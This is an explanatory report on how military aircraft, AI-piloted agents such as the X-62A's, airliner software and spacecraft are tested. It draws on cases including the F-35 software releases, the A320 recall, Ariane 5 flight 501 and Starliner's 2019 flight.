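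The programme's managers said the pilots aboard never had to take control from an agent. This is encouraging, but the safety trips can disconnect an agent without a pilot's decision, and neither magazine reports how often that happened. Even if all 21 flights were free of dangerous behaviour, the true rate of dangerous flights could still be as high as about 13%, at 95% confidence. This calculation assumes a single unchanged agent, but the team kept altering and replacing its agents. The managers would not say how often the agents won, because the results were classified.

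### Missile evasion and live sensors

In autumn 2025, Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin flew agents that had learned to dodge simulated missiles, in a project called Have Remy. During training, engineers varied the simulated conditions at random, hoping that real flight conditions would fall within the range. They moved the best agents through increasingly realistic simulators, and at least five flew. Aerospace America reports about half a dozen flights, and Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* counts more than 100 test points. The company says its engineers could recreate the agents' in-flight behaviour in simulation and send corrected versions to the aircraft within hours.

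Most of the manoeuvres were familiar to fighter pilots, but once an agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, making a wide outside turn that lifted the crew out of their seats. A test engineer expecting an ordinary left turn would have predicted both the bank and the acceleration in the wrong direction.

The earlier flights had also been artificial in important ways. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, pointed out that the X-62A had not used real-world sensors or faced uncooperative opponents. The Test Pilot School addressed the lack of real-world sensors in April 2026 with a programme called HAVE HEAT, in which AI agents used data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A to intercept a crewed T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts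 in eight flights.

In the previous dogfights, people had locked onto the target for the agent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Kohler's official account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, doesn't describe how engineers trained the new agents. The intercepts are therefore stronger evidence for an AI agent's ability to use live sensor data than for the reliability of reinforcement learning.

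A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tried an agent from another supplier and stricter rules to keep the aircraft within limits that the user sets. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier X-62A flights with another guard, which gradually blends the pilot's commands with a safe manoeuvre near a limit. The guard kept the aircraft within its limits in all 14 test scenarios over five flights, even when the pilot tried to exceed them. But a human was flying, and an agent might send combinations of commands that no pilot would try. Engineers are now fitting the X-62A with a new radar, and the Air Force expects testing to resume in early 2027 with more elaborate tests.

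### Uncrewed fighters

The Air Force is also testing two prototype *collaborative combat aircraft*, uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. Anduril's YFQ-44A followed that October, and the company emphasised that its first flight was semi-autonomous (Losey, 2025, *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*). A semi-autonomous aircraft can manoeuvre by itself but takes direction from people. It need not use machine learning, since programmers can write rules for flying a route or keeping formation.

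On 6 April 2026, a General Atomics YFQ-42A drone crashed shortly after take-off from the company's airfield near Palmdale, California. Nobody was hurt. Geekweek's *Katastrofa drona przyszłości. YFQ-42A spadł z nieba tuż po starcie* reported that General Atomics stopped test flights and that the Air Force took part in the inquiry. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reported that the company traced the crash to the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software and resumed flying after safety reviews.

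That explanation comes from the manufacturer, and nothing in it suggests that a learned component was involved. Conventional software can easily miscalculate weight, so the crash is poor evidence about the dangers of AI. It does show the risk of testing without a safety pilot, who was the last protection on the X-62A.

Both aircraft have since undergone more demanding tests. In October 2026, the Air Force showed that an F-22 could direct a YFQ-44A in flight, according to *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026). *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on 1 December that the YFQ-42A had fired a missile from its internal bay at a digital target. These are useful tests of communications and weapons, but they don't show how well a machine-learned pilot would perform.

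### What the Pentagon's guidebooks add

In 2023, a National Academies committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. The Department of Defense published two guidebooks for developmental testers in 2025. Both are advisory, and the department's web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* states that formally approved policy on the subject is not yet available.

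The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) leaves out AI that follows written rules because ordinary software testing already covers it. For learned components, it advises testers to start work long before there is a finished system to fly, evaluate the training data as well as the model, help write testable requirements, and supplement physical tests with mathematical proofs. It leaves a fuller discussion of reinforcement learning to a later edition, although the X-62A's dogfighting agents had learned that way.

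September's guide, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers both learned and rule-based autonomy. It warns that when a system acts without human control, responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designers, developers and testers. Its recommended methods include STPA and run-time assurance, the general name for guards such as the X-62A's safety trips. It also adds several methods to ordinary developmental test:

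- *Boundary testing* uses automated searches to find conditions in which a small change makes the system behave very differently.
- *Cognitive instrumentation* records what the system perceived and decided, as well as what the aircraft did.
- *Task-based certification* approves the system for one task at a time, much as a squadron qualifies a new pilot.
- *Post-acceptance testing* continues after the military has taken delivery.

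### Between the test points

Engineers can use a build-up to predict how an aircraft will behave in conditions they haven't flown only if its behaviour changes gradually. According to the Pentagon's web page, testers can cover a system with a vast number of possible states only if they can describe its performance well enough to estimate results between and beyond the test points. Testers have no underlying theory for doing this with learned systems.

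With the pod under the wing, physics gave the engineers good reason to expect that damping at 375 knots would lie between the values at 350 and 400. They have no such reason with a learned controller. Suppose an agent pulls 4 g when its opponent is 3,000 feet away and 5 g at 2,000 feet, with everything else the same. If its command can change by at most *L* for each foot of distance, the hardest it could pull anywhere between the two points is

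(4 + 5 + 1,000 × *L*) ÷ 2

If *L* is 0.002 g per foot, the largest possible command is 5.5 g, well within the F-16's limit of 9 g. If *L* is 0.02, it is 14.5 g, so two successful tests have not ruled out a command that would overstress the aircraft. To get a similar margin with this steeper agent, the team would have to place its test points ten times closer together. Because an agent responds to many quantities at once, such as speed, altitude and distance, doing this for six of them would take about a million times as many tests. Engineers can calculate a value of *L* for some frozen networks, but it is often far larger than the network's steepest actual change.

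A conventional aircraft's behavior can also change suddenly, such as when a wing stalls or software switches modes at a set speed. But engineers know roughly where the stall occurs and programmed the mode switch themselves, so they can test on either side of each. They don't know where a learned agent's behavior will change suddenly, and some of these changes are unavoidable. If an opponent is directly ahead, the agent has to turn left or right, and a tiny difference in the opponent's position may reverse its choice.

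In Prince's article *The AI Test Force*, Colonel James Valpiani, then the head of the Test Pilot School, said that testers could ask a machine-learning algorithm to do the same thing twice and get completely different results. Freezing the network doesn't solve this in flight, because the wind, speed and positions always differ slightly between attempts at the same test point.

The X-62A's build-up was therefore a good test of the safety trips and of the aircraft's response to hard manoeuvring, but a much weaker test of the agents. A safe pass at 2,000 feet doesn't show what the same agent would do at 1,500 feet, or at 2,100 feet with a slightly different angle. Testers can run millions of simulated fights to look for sudden changes in the agent's behaviour between the tested conditions, then fly the most worrying cases. But as Shield AI found, simulation doesn't match flight exactly, so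 an abrupt change may occur under different conditions in flight than in simulation.

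## Operational and follow-on test

Operational and follow-on testers find many faults that developmental testers missed, because ordinary crews and mechanics use the aircraft in conditions the designers didn't choose. But the testers have few missions, and on the F-35 fighter, new software has often been too unstable to test properly.

### Designing an operational test

Operational test agencies are independent of the programme office because it has a schedule and a budget to protect. They use ordinary crews, since the developer's test pilots know the system's quirks and may work around them without noticing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires the crews to face extreme weather and the full range of threats expected during the system's life, including jamming and cyberattacks. Testers base the missions on how the military plans to fight, and include the other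 aircraft and units the system would work with.

Testers judge three main qualities. *Effectiveness* is whether a unit can accomplish its mission with the system. *Suitability* is whether the unit can keep the system working, so testers record breakdowns and repair times. A fighter that wins its mock battles but is under repair most days is effective but unsuitable. *Survivability* is whether the system can avoid or withstand attack.

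To learn which conditions cause trouble, testers vary them according to a plan. Suppose a fighter has a new pod for finding vehicles, and testers want to know how darkness, haze and enemy radars affect it. With two settings for each, there are eight combinations. Testers who can afford only four missions might choose these:

| Mission | Light | Air | Enemy radars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Night | Haze | Many |
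| 2 | Night | Clear | Few |
| 3 | Day | Haze | Few |
| 4 | Day | Clear | Many |

Each setting appears in two missions, and each pair of settings from different conditions appears together in one. Testers can therefore compare the two night missions with the two day missions without haze or radars biasing the result. They fly the missions in random order because crews improve with practice, which would otherwise make the later conditions look easier.

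Halving the number of missions makes some causes impossible to separate. If the pod fails only in mission 1, the problem could be darkness with haze, darkness with many radars, haze with many radars, or all three together. Testers would need the other four missions to find out. This is especially concerning for a learned component, which may work in darkness and in haze but fail when they occur together, for no physical reason an engineer could have predicted.

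### What 30 missions can show

Suppose the pod works on all 30 missions of a test. If its true reliability per mission is *R*, the chance of 30 successes in a row is *R*³⁰. Testers set this to 5%, as with the failure-free test hours discussed earlier:

*R*³⁰ = 0.05, so *R* = 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.905

They can say with 95% confidence that the pod works on at least about 90% of missions. A single failure weakens the claim noticeably, and stronger claims soon become expensive:

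| Missions flown | Failures | Reliability shown at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 90% |
| 30 | 1 | 85% |
| 59 | 0 | 95% |
| 299 | 0 | 99% |

The result applies only to the mix of conditions the crews flew in. If testers spread 30 missions over the eight combinations, each gets about four, and four successes show a reliability of only 47% for that combination. The calculation also assumes the missions are independent, which is doubtful when the same crew flies the same aircraft twice in an afternoon.

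Testers therefore add evidence from simulators, training exercises and developmental flights. The Pentagon's instruction encourages this, but testers must first decide whether each set of data is good enough, and they must reconsider data that later hardware or software changes may have made obsolete. The agencies must still hold dedicated operational tests.

### The F-35's initial operational test

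The F-35 is a single-seat strike fighter that the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps fly in three versions. Its initial operational test began with flights in December 2018 and ended in September 2023 with 64 trials in the Joint Simulation Environment, a simulator in Maryland. Pilots flew the simulated fighters together against dense modern air defences that the military can't reproduce on its flying ranges. The simulator was years late, which delayed the decision on full-rate production.

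The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, completed its report on the F-35 in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production the following month, according to the office's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. By then the factory had delivered hundreds of aircraft, so the test came too late to prevent large purchases of an unproven design. The report covered effectiveness, suitability and survivability, but it is classified, so the public can't learn how well the aircraft performed in the simulated battles.

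More is known about the F-35's suitability. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, a review of the programme in fiscal 2025, concluded that the fleet still fell short of its requirements. According to TechRadar's *800 F-35 airplane fleet struggles to justify its $1.6 trillion price tag*, GAO found that the share of aircraft able to fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025, and the share able to fly all of them fell from 38% to 25%. Air Force officials blamed these declines on late software for new aircraft, corrosion and other problems.

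### Testing later F-35 software

The initial test covered a configuration called Block 3F, and the programme has since been adding new functions through successive software releases. A joint team from the United States, Britain and Australia tests these releases in three ways. In *capability test events*, crews test a new function or a repair in small, controlled scenarios, often with unfinished software. In *mission area trials*, they take the aircraft into large exercises with other forces. In *dedicated operational test*, they fly full missions with the version that squadrons will receive.

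The plan was to deliver small improvements often. DOT&E compared the last three releases for aircraft with the older computers:

| | 30R06 | 30R07 | 30R08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions planned | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Versions needed | 7 | 8 | At least 13 |
| Planned release | April 2021 | May 2022 | March 2023 |
| Actual release | September 2021 | May 2022 | Still not released in September 2025 |
| All planned functions included? | Yes | No | No |

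In February 2024, the team stopped operational testing of 30R08 because of critical faults and poor stability. It allowed limited testing to resume that October, but spent most of the following year helping the developers find faults in interim versions. In fiscal 2025 it wrote 17 deficiency reports on the release, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the reports were about functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate regression testing. Dedicated operational test began in September 2025.

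Newer F-35s have different computers and displays, and their software is further behind. By the end of September 2025, the manufacturer had delivered 158 of these aircraft with a cut-down version of the software. None of those delivered to the US services were combat-capable, and no dedicated operational test had taken place. The programme office judged the first two software versions unsuitable for operational testing.

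The test team also lacks equipment. Most missions need eight working aircraft, so the team has to equip 12 because some are always under repair. It carried out only three of nine planned cybersecurity tests in fiscal 2025, mainly because it had lost staff. The simulator needs its own update for 30R08, and the programme didn't expect to approve that update for operational test until at least late 2026, more than three years after the software should have reached squadrons.

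The Air Force's F-22 fighter also gets a series of software releases, each with its own test plan. DOT&E approved the test plan for the fourth release in January 2025 and observed the tests in February. The results are classified, so outsiders can compare the pace of the two programmes but not the quality of their software.

### Learning from aircraft in service

Squadrons and airlines fly far more hours than testers can, so some faults appear only in service. Military crews and mechanics describe them in *deficiency reports*, which stay open until someone confirms the repair. Civil aviation uses *occurrence reporting*. European law gives pilots, mechanics and controllers 72 hours to report certain dangerous events. A US manufacturer must tell the FAA within 24 hours of establishing that certain serious failures have occurred. If an authority decides that a design is unsafe, it can issue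 an *airworthiness directive*, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or restrict every affected aircraft.

Operational and follow-on testing depends on people noticing and recording problems. F-35 pilots sometimes have to restart their mission systems in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. The aircraft's maintenance database can't log these restarts automatically, and DOT&E found that pilots under-report them, so the official figures overstate reliability. A wrong answer from a learned component would be even easier to miss, because it may not require a restart.

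### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without any command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on, and the aeroplane lost little height. The crew diverted to Tampa, where ambulances took about 15 people to hospital.

Airbus suspected one of the two computers that control the elevators and ailerons, which pitch and roll the aeroplane. On 28 November, it announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls needed. Engineers have known for decades that a fast particle can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1. Some space-weather scientists doubted that the particle came from the sun, which had not been unusually active on the day of the incident, and suggested a cosmic ray from farther away.

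The suspect computers were running a recent software version, L104. EASA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before carrying passengers again. It warned that in the worst case the fault could move the elevators far enough to overload the airframe. About 6,000 aircraft were affected, more than half of the A320 family in service. Mechanics could reload the software on most of them in two or three hours, but some older aircraft needed different computers. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work, according to Airbus.

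Airbus did not explain at the time which change in L104 had caused the weakness or which test should have revealed it. If its account is right, engineers had approved an update without discovering that corrupted data could get through and move the elevators. Ordinary flight testing would have been very unlikely to reveal this. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, logs 18 million hours annually. If the fault appeared once in that time, the chance of it appearing during a 3,000-hour test programme would have been about 1 in 6,000.

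Engineers could find such a weakness on the ground by flipping bits in the computer's memory during a simulated flight, but only if they chose the right bits at the right moments. The trigger can depend on precise timing, as it did in an earlier case. In 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down twice, injuring more than 100 people, after a faulty unit sent brief spikes in angle-of-attack data. Australian investigators found that the flight-control software could filter out most spikes, but not two that arrived 1.2 seconds apart.

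Airlines fixed the A320s quickly because they could go back to an older software version with a long record. An operator of a learned component could do the same if it had kept the earlier network, unless conditions had changed so much that the earlier network was now worse.

### The case against separate test phases

In 2023, the National Academies committee objected to separate test phases because AI models need frequent retraining, which requires a steady supply of data from real use. If developers hand a finished model to separate testers who take months to report, the results may describe a model that is no longer in use. The committee wanted testing to be continuous and a senior Air Force official to be responsible for testing AI.

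Experience with the F-35's conventional software supports part of this argument. By flying unfinished versions, operational crews found faults that they would otherwise have found too late. But they also spent most of a year helping the developer and still could not say whether the release was fit for combat. The committee made a good case against separate test phases, but that case does not justify abolishing independent testers. Testers can start early and keep testing without losing their independence, as long as they don't work for the people whose product they are judging.

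Since then, the Pentagon has mostly allowed the phases to overlap. It has published developmental test guidebooks for AI and autonomy, and its test office sponsored university research on systems that keep changing. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024) came out of that research. General policy has been slower to change. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations, including that the services involve testers in planning how to buy a system and test it in repeated cycles. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. In a letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), two Democratic members of Congress complained that the department and the services had not addressed any of the recommendations by August 2026.

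### The manual on AI-enabled systems

The most specific response is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024. It requires operational testing of AI to keep pace with the model's development and to continue after the system enters service. In July 2026, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list of the renamed Department of War, still showed the manual without changes.

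The manual mainly addresses *supervised learning*, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature. It therefore does not cover the X-62A's dogfighting agents.

Much of the manual concerns data. It distinguishes four sets:

| Data | Use | Do the developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the model | Yes |
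| Validation | Tuning it during training | Yes |
| Test | Checking the finished model | Yes |
| Independent test | Judging how it will perform in operation | No |

The independent set must share no examples with the other sets. It must include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, allow for erroneous inputs, and grow over time. Withholding it from developers matters because those who know its examples can, even unintentionally, produce a model that does well on them and badly elsewhere.

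Testers must then evaluate the model inside the complete system, with its users. They check whether users can predict what the model will do and react when it does something unexpected. If developers compress the model to fit an aircraft's computer, testers must consider whether this changes its performance. They also attack the model, for example by corrupting its training data or disguising a target. Each test team must include experts in AI or autonomy, and its plans must cover how to detect changes in the incoming data and how to return to an earlier version of the model if the new one performs badly.

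These requirements are sensible, but the manual sets no pass mark and does not specify how much independent data is enough. Each programme has to decide both, and the quality of those decisions depends on the people who make and review them.

### Staff cuts at the test office

Many of those reviewers worked for DOT&E, the office whose staff Defense Secretary Hegseth cut in May 2025. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. In a speech that November, he argued more generally that the Pentagon should "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", meaning that it should accept more failed purchases so that troops get new weapons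 sooner.

The office had 94 staff before the order, fewer than authorised. The order also ended contractor support within a week and removed all but one of the senior civilian posts. GAO found that staff lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor managed it, and that they had less space for classified work. Some staff took on programmes outside their expertise, particularly in electronic warfare. They also worried that the services could use a fast purchasing route to avoid operational tests. In February 2026, the office was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 efforts on that route, Military Times reported.

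Robert Behler, who led the office during the first Trump administration, predicted that it would not be able to meet its legal duties, according to CBS News. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argued that the military would lose far more money on faulty weapons than it saved. Senator Warren's office objected that the Pentagon had produced no analysis to justify the cuts.

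The critics have good evidence that the office can do less, but not yet that anyone has been harmed as a result. The Pentagon has a fair point that slow testing also has drawbacks, since troops may have to wait for a useful weapon. But the F-35's delays came mainly from unstable software and a shortage of test aircraft, and shrinking the oversight office doesn't fix either problem.

The Pentagon no longer publishes the office's annual reports, the source of the F-35 details above. Its reason, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, which cites the magazine Responsible Statecraft, was that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details and identify American weaknesses. An enemy would certainly be interested in missed cybersecurity tests, but the law requires an unclassified version for Congress, and previous administrations published the reports for decades.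 The Biden administration also tried to restrict them, then backed down.

### When retraining should reopen testing

Even retraining on the same data can change a model's answers, because training involves chance. Under Manual 5000.101, each programme has to decide in advance what will trigger new operational testing, and its test plan must describe how often the model is trained and which tests follow. The manual sets no general threshold. A reasonable approach is to match the new tests to what has changed:

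| Change | Main danger | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, same job and sensors | Wrong answers in conditions that the old model handled well | Repeat all the model's tests on withheld data, then test the whole system where its answers have changed |
| Model compressed or moved to another computer | Small numerical differences or late answers | The same, on the real computer |
| New sensor, region or enemy tactic | The old test data no longer represents the job | Gather new independent data and fly new operational missions |
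| New task or display for the crew | Crews misunderstand or misuse the answers | Repeat the operational test with typical crews |
| Same model, but its inputs have drifted | Old results no longer apply | Restrict its use until testers have checked it in the new conditions |

A retrained model needs these tests even if its average score improves. Suppose a model identifies vehicles correctly in 1,900 of 2,000 withheld images, and a retrained version gets 1,920 right. The new version may have corrected 80 old mistakes and made 60 new ones. If all 60 are among the 100 images taken over snow, the new version is much worse for a squadron in the Arctic. Testers therefore need to compare the versions image by image and set a minimum score for each important condition.

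Withheld data also loses its value if developers test models against it repeatedly. Suppose an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developers retrain it 20 times and submit each version, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Testers can limit this risk by restricting the number of attempts, revealing only whether the model passed, and regularly adding new data.

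Testers can reuse some flight evidence by running recorded sensor data from earlier missions through the new model. If its outputs match the old model's, the earlier flight results still count as evidence for it under those conditions. This works for a model that only labels images, but much less well for one that flies the aircraft. Once the new model gives a different command, the aircraft would follow a different path, and the recording no longer shows what its sensors would have detected.

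A programme that retrained a model every month and repeated a 30-mission test each time would need 360 missions a year. Few programmes could fly that many, so most would have to retrain less often, rely more on simulation, or limit what the new version may do until it has flown enough missions.

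## Testing spacecraft software before launch

Because most spacecraft can't make a trial flight, engineers have to find as many software faults as they can on the ground and make sure the spacecraft can survive the rest until controllers send a fix. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996 and Boeing's Starliner capsule failed in 2019 because of faults that feasible ground tests would have exposed.

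### What engineers cannot reproduce on the ground

Engineers can shake a spacecraft, chill it in a vacuum chamber and expose its chips to radiation, but they can't do all of this at once while it follows its planned route. They can't create some conditions at all. For example, a rocket's inertial unit measures acceleration, and no test bench can keep accelerating it as a launch does, so engineers feed artificial acceleration signals into the unit's electronics to make its software perform the same calculations as in flight.

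Controllers can often replace faulty software by radio, but only if the spacecraft still has power, points an antenna the right way and can run enough of the old program to receive the new one. A signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, according to Buntz (2026), in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*. Controllers' response to a fault there therefore can't arrive until 8 to 48 minutes after it happens. A Mars landing takes about seven minutes, so the software has to handle any fault during landing without their help.

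To make up for this, engineers try to *test as they fly*, which means running the flight software on flight computers, with the settings and order of commands planned for the mission. They use test beds much like the aircraft rigs described earlier. In *end-to-end rehearsals*, they simulate the whole mission, with the real controllers sending commands. NASA also uses *independent verification and validation*, in which engineers from outside the development team check the requirements, code and tests.

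Engineers can't rehearse a ten-year mission in full at normal speed, so they rehearse the critical phases separately. They must start each phase with the clock, fuel level and software settings from the end of the previous one. Otherwise, the software could pass the test for every phase and still fail in the transition between them.

### Fault protection and safe mode

*Fault protection* is the onboard software and circuitry that handles failures without waiting for instructions. Suppose a probe has two gyroscopes, which measure its rotation, and a camera that tracks the stars. If the gyroscope in use disagrees with the camera for more than two seconds, the software treats this as a symptom of a fault and compares the second gyroscope with the camera to isolate the cause. If those two agree, it switches to the second gyroscope.

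If the probe's onboard software can't find the cause of a fault, or the remedy doesn't work, it puts the probe into *safe mode*. The probe stops its scientific work, switches off equipment it doesn't need, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for commands from Earth. Controllers can then take days to diagnose the fault.

Testers inject faults to check the spacecraft's automatic fault responses, and feed in healthy but noisy data to check that the responses don't trigger unnecessarily. They repeat the tests for different phases of the mission, because stopping is sometimes dangerous. A probe that shuts down its engine while braking into orbit will fly past the planet. Designers may therefore disable some responses during such a manoeuvre, or make the computer restart and continue. NASA lists safe modes among the places where analysts should look for software faults. Run-time monitors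 in aircraft work similarly, but an aeroplane can't stop in flight to wait for instructions.

### Measuring which failures the sensors can detect

Fault protection can respond only to failures that affect some sensor. Engineers can check which failures do with a *functional fault model*, a diagram that links each failure mode to the parts it affects and the sensors that could reveal it. *Verification of Functional Fault Models*, by Bis and Maul, describes such models that NASA uses for ground and space systems. The links can represent one effect turning into another, as when a hydraulic leak in one part causes low flow in the next.

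Software then activates the failure modes one at a time, follows their effects through the diagram and records which tests detect them. The result is a table of ones and zeros. In this invented example, a thruster should be firing but has failed, or its spare has a fault:

| Failure mode | Valve reads closed | Pipe pressure low | Thruster cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve stuck closed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
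| Pipe leaking | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter blocked | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Catalyst worn out | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Spare thruster's heater dead | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sensors detect four of the five failures, a detection coverage of 80%. They identify only two, the valve and the catalyst, because a leak and a blocked filter produce the same pattern of sensor readings. An alarm for high flow near the tank would distinguish those two, since a leak increases the flow and a blockage doesn't. The sensors miss the fifth failure, the dead heater, which would go unnoticed until the crew or controllers needed the spare thruster. Engineers could prevent this by giving the heater its own sensor.

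The model needs no detailed numbers, so engineers can use it before they have specified every part, when adding a sensor is still cheap. Without those numbers, though, it doesn't show whether an effect will be large enough to notice or appear soon enough to help. It also normally covers one failure at a time. In an example from Bis and Maul, a pump fault raises pressure and a leak lowers it. The model can't predict what the pressure sensor will read if both happen, unless engineers add the combination as a failure mode. Engineers also have to check the model itself, since even typing a zero for a letter O in a name could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

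### Ariane 5 flight 501

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 39 seconds after the start of its ignition sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a number too big for the space the software had reserved for it.

Ariane 5 had two inertial units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. The software came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. Part of it aligned the unit before launch by working out which way was down and which way was north. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software.

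The alignment program calculated a value related to horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value exceeded the limit. The standby unit shut down, and the active one followed less than a tenth of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred, and the force of the air tore the rocket apart.

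Engineers had known such conversions could fail. They had found seven variables at risk and protected four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the other three because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

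The supplier could have caught the fault by putting a unit on a turntable and injecting the accelerations expected on Ariane 5. Engineers had another chance to catch it when they simulated complete flights with much of the real equipment. They had planned to include the inertial units but decided in 1992 to use software models instead. They argued that the units were already qualified, that the test signals weren't precise enough, and that they needed a model to simulate failures. The Board accepted these points as technically valid but thought that including the real units was worth losing some precision.

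A functional fault model might not have shown any cause for concern, because the failure of one inertial unit was easy to detect and a second unit was there to take over. The designers had planned for random hardware failures, which seldom affect two units at once, so they specified that a unit should shut down after any software error.

The Board recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off, adding trajectory data to the specifications and tests, and running complete simulations before every mission with as much real equipment as possible. It also recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate after an error instead of stopping. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, treated the accident as a system engineering problem. The Board's evidence supports that view, since the code had worked on the rocket it was written for. Moving a trained neural network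 to a new vehicle would carry a similar risk.

### Starliner's 2019 flight

Boeing launched its Starliner capsule to the International Space Station without a crew on 20 December 2019. Starliner set its mission clock from the Atlas V rocket that carried it. The rocket sets the correct time during the last part of the countdown, but Starliner read the rocket's clock too early, nearly 11 hours before launch, according to a NASA statement reproduced in Orbiter.ch Space News' *NASA Shares Initial Findings from Boeing Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020).

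After Starliner separated from the rocket, its software carried out manoeuvres for the wrong point in the mission. The capsule missed the engine burn that should have put it on course for the station and used so much fuel that it could not get there later. Radio interference made it harder for controllers to intervene, but they saved the capsule, and it landed two days after launch.

The clock error prompted engineers to search the rest of the software while Starliner was still in orbit. They found a mistake in the commands for the service module, which the capsule discards before re-entry. The mistake could have caused the module's thrusters to push the module into the capsule after separation. Engineers were able to correct the software in time because the capsule was close to Earth and in no immediate danger.

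Before launch, Boeing sent Starliner's computers to Denver for a joint simulation with the rocket's maker, but the engineers stopped the simulation when the capsule separated from the rocket. Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, told Aerospace America that they would have seen the missed burn if they had continued a little longer. He said the team had chosen to test "chunks of the mission" and had not consciously cut corners. Ariane's engineers, by contrast, had simulated whole flights but without the units that failed.

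NASA and Boeing agreed on 80 recommendations. NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) lists 21 on testing and simulation, ten on software requirements, 35 on processes and operations, and seven on changes to the software. Boeing had to run an end-to-end test before each flight, with as much flight hardware as was available. NASA placed staff with Boeing's software team and promised to improve its independent verification, which hadn't caught either mistake. Boeing and NASA had closed all the actions by June 2021, according to AIAA's *NASA, Boeing Close Out All Actions from Starliner Review* (2021).

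Starliner reached the station on its second uncrewed flight, but three of its service module's thrusters failed on the way. According to Aerospace America, a later inquiry found that earlier investigations of Starliner's problems hadn't adequately addressed root causes. A complete software rehearsal might not have revealed the thruster problem, because a simulated thruster fails only in the ways its programmers have included.

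### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

Engineers can miss a fault even when they test a program thousands of times. In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe built to try out new technology. Controllers gave the program goals, and it made a detailed plan, carried out the plan and monitored the results. *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space* (SpaceDaily, 1999) explains that the program relied on knowledge of the probe's condition and of how to operate it. NASA described Remote Agent as artificial intelligence, but its models of the probe were written explicitly by engineers, who could inspect them, rather than learned.

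The team ran the program about 3,000 times on Earth. Two years before the flight, researchers had also applied *model checking* to part of it. A model checker explores every state that a simplified version of a program can reach, including those that occur only with unlucky timing. This is useful when several tasks run at once, because their steps can interleave in many ways. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 different orders, too many to test one by one. But if all that matters is how many steps each task has completed, the checker has to examine only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations.

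Remote Agent took control at 11 a.m. on Monday 17 May and dealt correctly with a simulated instrument failure. At 7 a.m. the next day, ground staff noticed that it hadn't shut down the ion engine as planned. According to Energy Daily's *HAL Gets A Bug In Deep Space*, they confirmed that the probe was safe and left the program running while they retrieved diagnostic data. The part of the program that issued commands had stopped, but other parts were still working. At 4:10 p.m., they sent a command to end the experiment.

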